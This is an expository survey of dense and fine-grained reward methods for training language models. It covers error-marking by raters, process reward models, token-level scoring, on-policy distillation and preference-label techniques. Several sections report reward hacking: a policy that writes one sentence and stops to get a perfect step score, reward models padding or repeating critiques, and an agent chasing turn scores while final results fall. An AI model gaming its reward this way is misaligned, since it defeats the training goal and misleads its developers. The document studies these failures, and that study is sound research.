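A person watching a car drive can score it twice a second, but nobody can score each token of a 500-token answer while reading it. Researchers who want a denser reward for a language model therefore either ask people for somewhat more detail, such as which sentence is wrong, or use software to compute the detail from labels on whole answers. Only the detail from people adds information about what they want, but computed detail can still speed up learning and takes none of the raters' time.

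### People who mark errors

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the value of asking people for more detailed feedback. T5-large, an early language model, used supplied passages to answer factual questions in roughly 100 words. Workers read one answer per question and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unsupported facts, and information missing from the answer as a whole. For comparison, the same group also read four answers to each question and gave a preference for each of the six possible pairs.

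Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so labeling 2,800 training questions by either method took roughly 280 hours and cost $4,600. Marking errors was no more expensive because comparing long answers is also slow. Workers also agreed with each other more often about specific errors than about which of two answers was better.

The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error. During reinforcement learning, the policy received a relevance score after each phrase, an accuracy score after each sentence, and a completeness score at the end. In tests on 200 new questions, human evaluators found fewer errors of fact and relevance in its answers than in those from a model trained on preference labels. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred the model trained on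 marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on preference labels in 24.5%. If they judged the same 200 questions, that is 61 wins against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement may come from asking people a clearer question rather than from denser rewards. Completeness improved clearly even though its score, like the preference score, came only once per answer. The completeness reward model also ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences.

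Designers also have to balance several scores against one another, as they do when writing a reward for driving. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance score, answers became about three-quarters longer because the model copied long stretches of the passages. When they removed the accuracy score, the model stopped using the passages and made up facts.

### Labels for every step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected much more detailed feedback. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI had labelers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

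That is about 11 labels per solution, but together they carry much less than 11 times as much information as a single label. For most of the data, the labeler stopped at the first mistake, so the labels mainly record where that mistake is. If the mistake could be in any of 12 steps, its location carries up to 3.6 bits.

The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Its score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so a solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, scores 0.60. They compared this model with an outcome reward model, trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. Software could check final answers automatically, so the outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions.

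Each reward model then ranked 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The process model's top choice was right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. The most common answer was right 61.3% of the time. The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems.

Human labels were too expensive for a controlled comparison, so Lightman and colleagues had their large process model label the training data for smaller reward models. With the same solutions and the same labeler, models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on whole-solution labels at every dataset size. Labeling wrong solutions that looked convincing was as effective as labeling about 2.6 times as many randomly chosen solutions. Similarly, the driving network learned more from rejecting a path that looked human than from rejecting an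 obviously bad one.

These experiments show that step labels make a reward model better at picking out correct solutions, but not that they make a policy learn faster, since none of the experiments trained a policy. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had compared step labels with whole-solution labels on school mathematics and found similar final accuracy, although step labels needed less data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two papers' results to the amount of supervision. In their own experiments, too, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of whole-solution labels, and step labels did better only at larger scale.

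### Why spreading out a score can help

Dividing one label among many tokens adds no information from humans, but the labels on thousands of other answers help identify which tokens were responsible for that label. For example, if answers with invented quotations lose most of their comparisons, a reward model can learn to lower its score at an invented quotation even though no rater marked one.

Denser rewards make credit assignment easier for the policy. A single total score is a noisy signal of how much any one sentence contributed. If 20 sentences contribute equally and independently to an answer's score, 95% of the variance in that score comes from the 19 sentences other than the one being judged.

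Another experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. GPT-2, an early language model, continued pieces of web text that tend to provoke offensive replies. The reward came from Perspective, a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 and was built from millions of human judgements. In one version, the policy received 1 − P(y) at the end, where P(y) is the toxicity of the whole text y. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence j:

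$$P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

This is the drop in toxicity caused by that sentence. As in potential-based shaping, the total differs from the single reward only by a constant, so both versions had the same goal and the same source of judgement.

The policy that received a reward after each sentence became less toxic in fewer training steps than the policy that received one reward per text. After training, the most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the policy with one reward and 0.192 before training. The policy with more rewards also stayed about as fluent as before, while the other became somewhat less fluent. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so a few extra scores per text were enough to make a difference. Scoring each sentence required more calls to the toxicity program.

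### Scoring an unfinished answer

Perspective can rate a text of any length, but a standard reward model gives a meaningful score only at the end of an answer. It produces a number after every token, but training adjusts only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that when such a model compares only the first halves of two answers, it usually does little better than chance at picking the one that people preferred.

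His method, temporally coherent reward modeling, trains the score after each token to predict the final score. Let s_k be the score after k tokens and s_K the score of the finished answer. The method adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss, for both answers in each pair:

$$0.01\sum_{k<K}\big(s_k - s_K\big)^2 \;+\; 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_{k-1} - s_k\big)^2$$

In each bracket, training adjusts the earlier score and holds the later one fixed, so the final score doesn't shift to match a poor early guess. The first penalty pulls every partial score toward the final one. If half the answers with the same opening end with a score of 2 and half with 0, the partial score with the smallest average error is 1, their average. The second penalty pulls each score toward the next one, which reduces random jumps between tokens.

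Nikulkov trained reward models of several sizes on about 72,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest of the same dataset. The table shows each model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer when given half of each answer, with its accuracy on complete answers in brackets. The DPO-based method uses the token scores that direct preference optimization produces as a by-product, and TC-λ is another method that smooths scores over time.

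| Starting model | Standard | DPO-based | TC-λ | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% (83.9%) | 73.6% (78.2%) | 52.6% (84.0%) | 63.5% (84.2%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% (90.3%) | 77.8% (83.0%) | 62.0% (90.0%) | 74.3% (90.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% (92.6%) | 79.8% (84.4%) | 71.7% (92.3%) | 84.7% (92.5%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% (93.5%) | 78.3% (82.6%) | – | 88.9% (93.6%) |

The new method made scores for partial answers much more informative without reducing accuracy on complete answers. The DPO-based scores were better on half-finished answers for the two smaller Qwen models but worse on complete answers for all the models.

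The change in score after each token shows what that token contributed. In one example, a model listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

These scores are still far less precise than human labels on steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on whether final answers were right had an average F1 score of 44.9. The best earlier method of this kind scored 43.2. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3, though its size may account for some of the lead.

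In Nikulkov's reinforcement learning experiments, a reward model with better partial scores saved compute but did not detectably improve the answers. He used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method that already spreads a single reward over tokens. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from each unfinished answer, and uses the changes in that prediction to assign credit. A temporally coherent reward model can make these predictions instead. When Nikulkov used one fixed network as both the reward model and the value model, peak memory fell by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In a similar setup that trained a small adapter for the value predictions, a language model judge preferred the resulting answers 33.7% of the time and those from standard training 34.3% of the time.

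### Sentences or tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue for scoring sentences rather than tokens, because people judge whether a claim is true or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token often means little by itself. Labels on whole answers are also noisy, and dividing a label among individual tokens can turn that noise into large, erratic rewards.

Their method leaves the reward model unchanged. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives, measures how the score of the whole answer changes, and estimates from this how strongly the sentence influences the score. A bargaining formula, designed to stop one sentence from taking nearly all the credit, converts these influences into positive weights uᵢ. If R is the score of the whole answer, sentence i receives

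$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R$$

A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, again with positive weights.

Since all the weights are positive, every sentence's reward has the same sign as the whole answer's. A false sentence in a good answer gets a smaller share of the positive reward but isn't penalized. Nikulkov's token-by-token changes and the toxicity rewards can be negative, so they can discourage one sentence while encouraging its neighbors.

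Chen and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared their full method with standard RLHF, with versions of their method that used only sentence weights or only token weights, and with two earlier methods, ABC and SCAR. ABC divides the score according to the reward model's attention to each token, and SCAR divides it according to how much each part adds to the score on average. The table shows how often each of two automatic judges preferred the full method's answer and how often it preferred the alternative's. The remaining cases were ties.

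| Alternative | Language model judge: full method | Language model judge: alternative | Reward model judge: full method | Reward model judge: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 53.0% | 36.5% | 51.1% | 39.5% |
| ABC | 51.5% | 38.0% | 48.7% | 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1% | 43.1% | 45.8% | 44.1% |
| Sentence weights only | 54.5% | 35.4% | 49.5% | 44.6% |
| Token weights only | 48.6% | 41.6% | 52.2% | 43.5% |

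The full method won every comparison, though it only barely beat SCAR with the reward model judge. The results don't show whether sentences are a better unit than tokens, because the sentence-only version lost to the full method by more than the token-only version did with the language model judge, but by less with the reward model judge. Stability is a stronger argument for sentences. At high learning rates, training with token weights alone was more likely to become unstable early on, while training with sentence weights stayed comparatively steady. The method also needs more compute because it has to score many altered versions of each answer.

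Token scores can work well in DPO, a more stable form of training. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the score that DPO gives an answer is a sum of token scores, β log(π(token)/π₀(token)). *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to let the trained model move further from the reference model on some tokens than on others. It reports win rates up to 7.5 percentage points higher than the best competing method on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, three tests of how well a model follows instructions. The token scores come from the same kind of preference labels that ordinary DPO uses, so the improvement needed no further human judgement.

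### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation gives the densest reward in any of these experiments. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the reward for token y_t, given the prompt x and the preceding tokens, is

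$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the student. If both models give a token a probability of 50%, the reward is zero. If the student gives it 50% and the teacher only 5%, the reward is −2.3. On average over the student's own choices, the reward is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, so the student maximizes it by behaving exactly like the teacher.

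This reward can show where a mistake began. In one example, the student had to work out how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and it treated the problem as pure arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed naturally from what the student had already written.

To test the effect of density, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, using one reward per answer. It then used the trained model as the teacher and distilled it into a fresh copy of the original model. The student therefore had the same architecture and starting point as the teacher, and had to learn only what the teacher had learned from sparse rewards. Distillation reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten gradient steps, compared with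 70 for reinforcement learning, a reduction of about 7 to 10 times.

The reduction in compute was larger, a factor of 50 to 100. The student could learn from shorter or unfinished answers, since the reward for a token doesn't depend on how the answer ends. It also needed fewer answers per update, because the extra bits in token scores make each update less noisy.

However, the teacher was a model that already had the policy the student had to learn. The 70 updates of reinforcement learning had to happen first, so distillation did not reduce the total amount of training in this experiment. Thinking Machines interpret reinforcement learning mainly as a search that uses most of its compute to try out strategies. Once the search has found a good strategy, a dense signal can teach it to another model with little compute. The experiment shows how much faster a model learns when something can score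 every token correctly, but not how to obtain such scores for a skill that no model has yet.

Developers often have a suitable teacher, because they train large models and then want smaller ones. Thinking Machines cite figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 team. A model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. With on-policy distillation instead, it reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher.

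Density alone doesn't explain these savings. Imitating a teacher's answers also gives feedback on every token, but on the teacher's text rather than the student's. In another experiment by Thinking Machines, raising a model's AIME score from 60% to 70% took 9 to 30 times less compute with on-policy distillation than with further imitation, although the imitation figure is extrapolated. A student that only imitates never practices recovering from its own mistakes. Cars that imitate recorded driving have the same problem, and takeovers address it similarly, because the person corrects the car in situations that the car itself has reached.

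The teacher's quality matters too. In Gernitis's experiment, scores from a larger model raised accuracy less than right-or-wrong verdicts did over the same number of updates. The teacher and student had not been trained from the same starting model, so learning to imitate the teacher may have changed the student in many ways that didn't improve accuracy. In Thinking Machines' test, in contrast, nearly all the differences between teacher and student came from training on mathematics.

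*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) used a further-trained copy of a model as the original's teacher. The copy was trained on attempts at 1,000 problems for dozens of updates, where standard practice stops at about four. It improved quickly at first, but it also drifted far from the original in ways that didn't improve its results. The researchers therefore used the copy only to score tokens. The reward for each token in the original attempts was the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the copy to its probability under the original. Training the original model on these rewards, with a limit on how far it could move, gave similar or better accuracy than the copy with much less drift. The token rewards all came from the same right-or-wrong verdicts, so the method got more out of the existing feedback.

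### Step scores that models exploit

A policy can exploit errors in any learned reward, as some of the Atari agents did, and denser scores give it more opportunities to do so. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only the scores of a process reward model, and tracked how often its final answers were correct.

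With Skywork's reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had raised the score, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, rewording lowered the score from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, even though the solutions seldom reached the right answer.

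With the other reward model, from Alibaba's Qwen team, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This reward model identifies the first wrong step, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution. A solution with one empty step contains no mistakes, so it gets the full score.

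These experiments are a harsh test of step scores. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so it produced few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce. It also received no reward for a correct final answer, although most developers would include one. The results show that step scores are unsafe as the only reward, but they don't rule out using them alongside a check of the final answer.

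The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, the company considers exploitation inevitable once a learned model scores the steps, and retraining that model to keep up takes more compute. The paper adds that these failures don't prove the approach cannot work.

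Sparse rewards were enough for DeepSeek because it could generate so many of them. It trained the first version of the model, R1-Zero, using only automatic checks of its final answers and their format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Having people judge that many answers would be impractical. The argument against step scores is therefore strongest where software can check the result, and weaker for tasks that need human judgement, where each label has to provide more information.

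### Making step scores safer

Several papers from 2026 respond to these objections. One approach is to use step scores early in training and then remove them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that learned to edit video over many turns. It received one reward for the final result and another from a judge that scored each turn for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the previous step. When the weight of the turn scores stayed fixed, the scores kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the final result fell. The model kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit.

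The researchers then reduced the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, which eased the problem. The model also reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than it did under the fixed weight, even though nothing rewarded this anymore. *DQN-TAMER* also reduces the weight of the teacher's advice as the agent learns.

Another approach is to check steps with a program instead of predicting whether they are right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds solutions from operations with declared input and output types, so that software can test every step against those types. This requires no step labels and leaves no learned judge for the model to exploit. But the check covers only what the types specify. For example, it can confirm that a step returned a date, but not that the date is correct.

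*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a reward model for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The step labels come from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, but the reward model reads only the written text. This addresses DeepSeek's concern about the quality and cost of labels. However, the reward model is still learned, so a policy might find ways to exploit it.

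Labels made by language models cost even less, but their quality varies with the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model searched for documents and used them to answer questions, while another language model labeled its steps. The researchers labeled 50 attempts by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 84% of the time. They also compared the automatic labels with those of a leading commercial-grade model using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning made up just a tenth of the steps in this comparison, so the weak labels did limited harm, but it makes up nearly every step of a long mathematical solution. The low agreement on reasoning supports DeepSeek's point that intermediate steps are hard to judge.

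### Learning from written critiques

Raters can also explain their judgements in words. A rater who writes that an answer cites the wrong law and ignores half of the question gives far more information than a preference label does, but the training procedure has to turn those words into a reward.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model that writes a critique before choosing between two answers. With preference labels alone, such a model gets a reward whenever its choice matches the person's. A random choice matches half the time, so the model can be rewarded even when its reasons are bad. The researchers added a reward for how closely the model's critique resembled one written by a person.

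The reward model learned to exploit this too. The researchers first rewarded recall, the share of the person's points that also appeared in the model's critique, and the model learned to write far too many criticisms. If a person makes three points and the model makes 30 that include all three, its recall is perfect even though 90% of its points have no match. The model's training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

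The F1 score penalizes this by combining recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match one of the person's. In the example, it falls to 0.18. But in long training runs, the model began to repeat the same criticism, and the similarity reward rose while the model's choices between answers became less accurate. The researchers then told the language model that measures similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

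In this method, the reward model receives the person's critique only as a similarity score. The score reflects how many points the model got right but not which ones it missed, so training loses much of the critique's detail.

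## Language model experiments with preference labels

Training can't yet use most of what a written critique contains, and language models are still usually trained on one binary label per pair of answers. But developers can choose which answers a person compares, how soon the model learns from the label, and what the training formula assumes about errors. Some experiments on these choices report that a model can learn as much from a tenth of the labels, but most of them used software in place of human raters.

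### From one round of labels to continuous updates

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four training methods that use binary labels. Each method started from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and received one label per prompt for up to 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64. The methods differed in which version of the model wrote the answers and how often that version was updated.

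Offline training collects all the labels first. The starting model writes both answers to every prompt, so the raters never see an answer from an improved model. The reward model then trains on the labels, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

Periodic training repeats this procedure after every 400 batches. It trains a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting point on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the next answers. Each batch has 64 labels, so an interval covers 25,600 labels and the policy changes only seven times over 200,000 labels. If people compared 500-token answers at 20 pairs an hour, labeling one interval would take 1,280 hours, a week's work for 32 full-time raters.

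Online training updates both networks after every batch. The current policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two of the sixteen, which the software picks at random. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 new labels. The policy then trains on the pair that the rater saw and on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. It takes further pairs from 64 new prompts without any labels. The strength of the update for each answer is

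$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where p is the reward model's probability that this answer beats the other one in its pair, and ε is a small positive constant. If p is 0.8 for one answer, it is 0.2 for the other. Ignoring ε, the updates are 0.3 and −0.3, so training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions.

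Asghari and colleagues call the constant ε an affirmative nudge. It deals with a common failure of online training, in which the model improves for a while and then gets much worse. Developers can also delay the failure with a lower learning rate or go back to a version saved before it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

Cars that learn from takeovers train online in this sense, since the person always corrects a recent policy. For language models, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats offline and online training as two ends of a scale. It uses DPO, which needs no separate reward model. After every s updates, the latest parameters are copied to the model that generates the answers. Training is fully online at s = 1, and larger values bring it closer to offline training.

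Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels. Their best version without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but could not compete with the online method that used one. A likely reason is that a reward model can also score answers that no rater has seen, so each label influences many more updates.

### Choosing which answers to compare

The fourth method, information-directed exploration, works like online training but differs in how it chooses the pair of answers for the rater to compare. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and many of them would improve the reward model very little. The method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, which together increase its size by less than 5%. Each network starts from different random weights and predicts which answer in a pair will win. The software sends the rater the pair on which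 the 100 predictions vary most.

As with the simulated drives that Sadigh and colleagues chose, close odds alone don't make a pair informative. If half of the networks give the first answer a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%, the label carries 0.53 bits about which half is right, but it carries none if every network gives that answer 50%.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The networks varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would show the reward model which reading people prefer.

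This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000, so it reached that level before periodic training would have retrained for the first time. Both changes contributed, since online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training.

Careful selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random and uncertainty-based selection for online DPO with the same number of labels per round, and found little advantage for uncertainty-based selection. Its selection rule may explain part of the difference from the DeepMind result. After a first stage based on uncertainty, the rule picks the pairs with the largest gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A label on such a pair usually matches the model's prediction, so it adds little information.

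### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need 1,000 times fewer labels than offline training once it had received a million. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model after n labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants a and b differ between methods, and a larger b means faster improvement. The new method's tenfold saving at 20,000 labels was measured, but the projected thousandfold saving at a million labels assumes that both curves keep their shape far beyond the data. The projection compares a million labels for the new method with a billion for offline training, and a billion is 5,000 times more than any run used. For the saving to grow that much, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8,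 the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

The simulated rater was a reward model that developers built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and real human judgements. It chose between answers at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it made mistakes on close pairs, but fatigue and shifting standards did not affect its choices. The same model was used to calculate the final win rates, so a policy that learned its quirks would score higher for doing so.

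Human raters would also make online training slower. Each update has to wait for a batch of 64 labels, which would take about three minutes if 64 people worked at once on 500-token answers. Collecting 20,000 labels would take 313 batches, or about 16 hours plus computing time. With the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes, a six-week contract would allow only six updates. Much of the saving in labels therefore depends on raters returning them quickly.

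### Ties and degrees of preference

Raters often give more detail than a binary label. For Meta's Llama 3, they marked preferences as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that training treated the top two grades as the same and discarded comparisons with the lower two.

Liu and colleagues convert each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1, the share of people who would prefer the first answer. A clear win is 1, a tie is 0.5 and "slightly better" might be 0.75. They suggest telling raters what share of people each grade stands for. If the reward model scores the two answers R₁ and R₂, training reduces

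$$-Z\log\sigma(R_1-R_2) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(R_2-R_1)$$

where σ is the sigmoid. With Z = 1 this is the usual formula, and a larger gap between the scores always reduces it. With Z = 0.5 it is smallest when the scores are equal, and with Z = 0.8 when the first answer leads by 1.39 points. A graded label can therefore teach the reward model how large the gap should be.

Grades also reduce random variation in the labels. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer. A binary label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. With ties allowed, the label can be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. A scale with a grade at 0.8 reduces the variance to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the labels are right on average, a finer scale never makes it easier for a reward model to fit random noise.

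To test the benefit, they had a 27-billion-parameter reward model estimate the true share for each of about 80,000 answer pairs. They drew labels of different richness from these estimates and trained two small reward models on them, with five runs for each kind of label. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a separate collection of answer pairs.

| Label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
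|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie option. All versions scored between 93% and 94% on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so the kind of label hardly mattered there. The simulated raters used every scale without bias, but people may not. In White and colleagues' study of ratings for robot clips, adding an eighth class seemed to make the ratings worse.

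In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed within about two points of the accuracy without ties until the share passed 75%. A reward model trained only on ties failed, because it can fit them all by giving every answer the same score.

Including ties improved the size of the score gaps much more than it improved accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured how well each reward model's probabilities matched the estimated true shares, on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.69. The Gemma model scored 6.48 without ties, because it was often extremely confident about close pairs, and 0.60 with 25% ties. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps as well as the ranking, so this improvement may matter more for the policy than the accuracy figures suggest. The study did not train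 a policy to test this.

### Comparing two preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, measure the strength of preferences without asking for grades. A rater who prefers A to B and C to D also says which of the two preferences is stronger. If it is the first, A should lead B by more than C leads D. Training then reduces

$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

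where each m is the model's current score gap for that pair, calculated as in DPO. If the weaker pair has a gap of 1, a gap of 2 in the stronger pair counts as a lead of only 1, so training keeps widening it. The algorithm treats the weaker gap as fixed. Otherwise, the model could reduce the total by reversing the weaker preference.

The researchers trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on a public dataset whose preferences come from scores given by language models. They used these scores to decide which of two preferences was stronger, and matched the preferences in two ways. Random matching pairs preferences at random, so strong ones appear more often as the stronger of the two. Balanced matching pairs every preference with two weaker ones. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly, and how often a larger reward model scored its answers higher than those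 of standard DPO.

| Training method | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Same required gap for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Required gap taken from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Preferences compared, random matching | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Preferences compared, balanced matching | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The version trained with balanced matching ranked answers most accurately but did not write the best ones. Balanced matching gives weak preferences more weight, which improved accuracy on close pairs but reduced it on clear ones. Its high accuracy may not come from the extra labels, since accuracy rose slightly when the researchers replaced the judgements about strength with coin flips. The win rate fell, however, so the information about strength did improve the answers.

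In a more realistic test, 5,000 preferences were paired at random, and GPT-4.1 judged which preference in each pair was stronger. The model trained on these judgments beat standard DPO in 62.2% of comparisons, while a model trained with required gaps taken from the numerical scores won 56.9%.

These extra judgements would take people a long time. Each requires reading two pairs of answers, and the method uses twice as many of these judgements as ordinary preferences. If every answer had 500 tokens, reading for 5,000 ordinary preferences would take 250 hours, and reading for the 10,000 judgements about strength would take another 1,000. The experiments compare methods with the same number of ordinary preferences, so they don't show whether it would be better to use the extra 1,000 hours to collect 20,000 more binary labels.

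### Random flips

Label errors reduce what a model can learn, but the damage depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on 40,000 preference labels and corrupted 10% to 40% of them, apparently at random. They compared the standard reward model with one that builds each score from many hidden features. The features and their weights cannot be negative, and training pushes most of them toward zero, so the model has to explain the labels with few features.

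With 40% of labels wrong, this design improved accuracy by up to 16.7% and came close to a standard reward model trained with 10% to 20% of labels wrong. By the noisy-label formula, a label with a 40% error rate carries about one-eighteenth as much information as one with a 10% error rate. The design can't restore the information lost to wrong labels, so it must make better use of what remains.

The method also helped when no noise was added. A model trained with it on 40,000 labels was more accurate on all four test collections than a standard reward model trained on 400,000, for both small Gemma models in the study. This seems to be partly because the new model relies less on length. On test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the new one.

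### Flips that depend on the content

Random labeling errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but errors that depend on the content do not, because they repeatedly train the model toward the same mistake. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested content-dependent errors by flipping the labels of pairs chosen by a simple formula, based on features such as the length of the two answers. Long answers take more effort to compare, so people may well make more mistakes on them.

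Their remedy changes the training formula. Let p be the model's probability for the recorded choice and ε the chance that this particular label was flipped. The probability of recording that choice is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Other methods use one value of ε for all pairs, but this one estimates it for each pair with a small second model. Suppose the language model gives the recorded choice a 10% chance. Standard DPO then updates toward that choice with strength 0.9. If ε is 0.1, the strength falls to 0.4, and if ε is 0.5, the label has no effect. Above 0.5 the update reverses, because the label is more likely to be wrong than right.

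The table shows results for a language model with one billion parameters on a dataset in which the preferred answers are usually much better than the rejected ones. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often another language model rates its answers above those it wrote before preference training. The fixed-rate method, cDPO, assumes the same error rate for every label.

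| Labels flipped | DPO: accuracy | DPO: win rate | Fixed rate: accuracy | Fixed rate: win rate | Rate per pair: accuracy | Rate per pair: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 99.2% | 88.4% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 93.2% | 57.0% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 62.3% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 73.3% | 37.8% | 99.0% | 87.7% |
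| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% | 49.1% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

Flipping 10% of labels lowered the accuracy of standard DPO by only five points but made the model's answers worse than they were before training. Gao, Alon and Metzler found in 2024 that a ten-point rise in the share of flipped labels can reduce the win rate by 30%, and the drop here was larger. Assuming a fixed error rate reduced the damage to the answers somewhat but did not improve accuracy.

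Estimating the error rate for each pair recovered almost everything, even with 40% of labels flipped. Random flips at that rate would be much harder to overcome, because each label would carry at most 0.03 bits and a model would need far more labels to learn as much. Flips that follow a rule don't destroy the information, since a learner that works out the rule can reverse the wrong labels.

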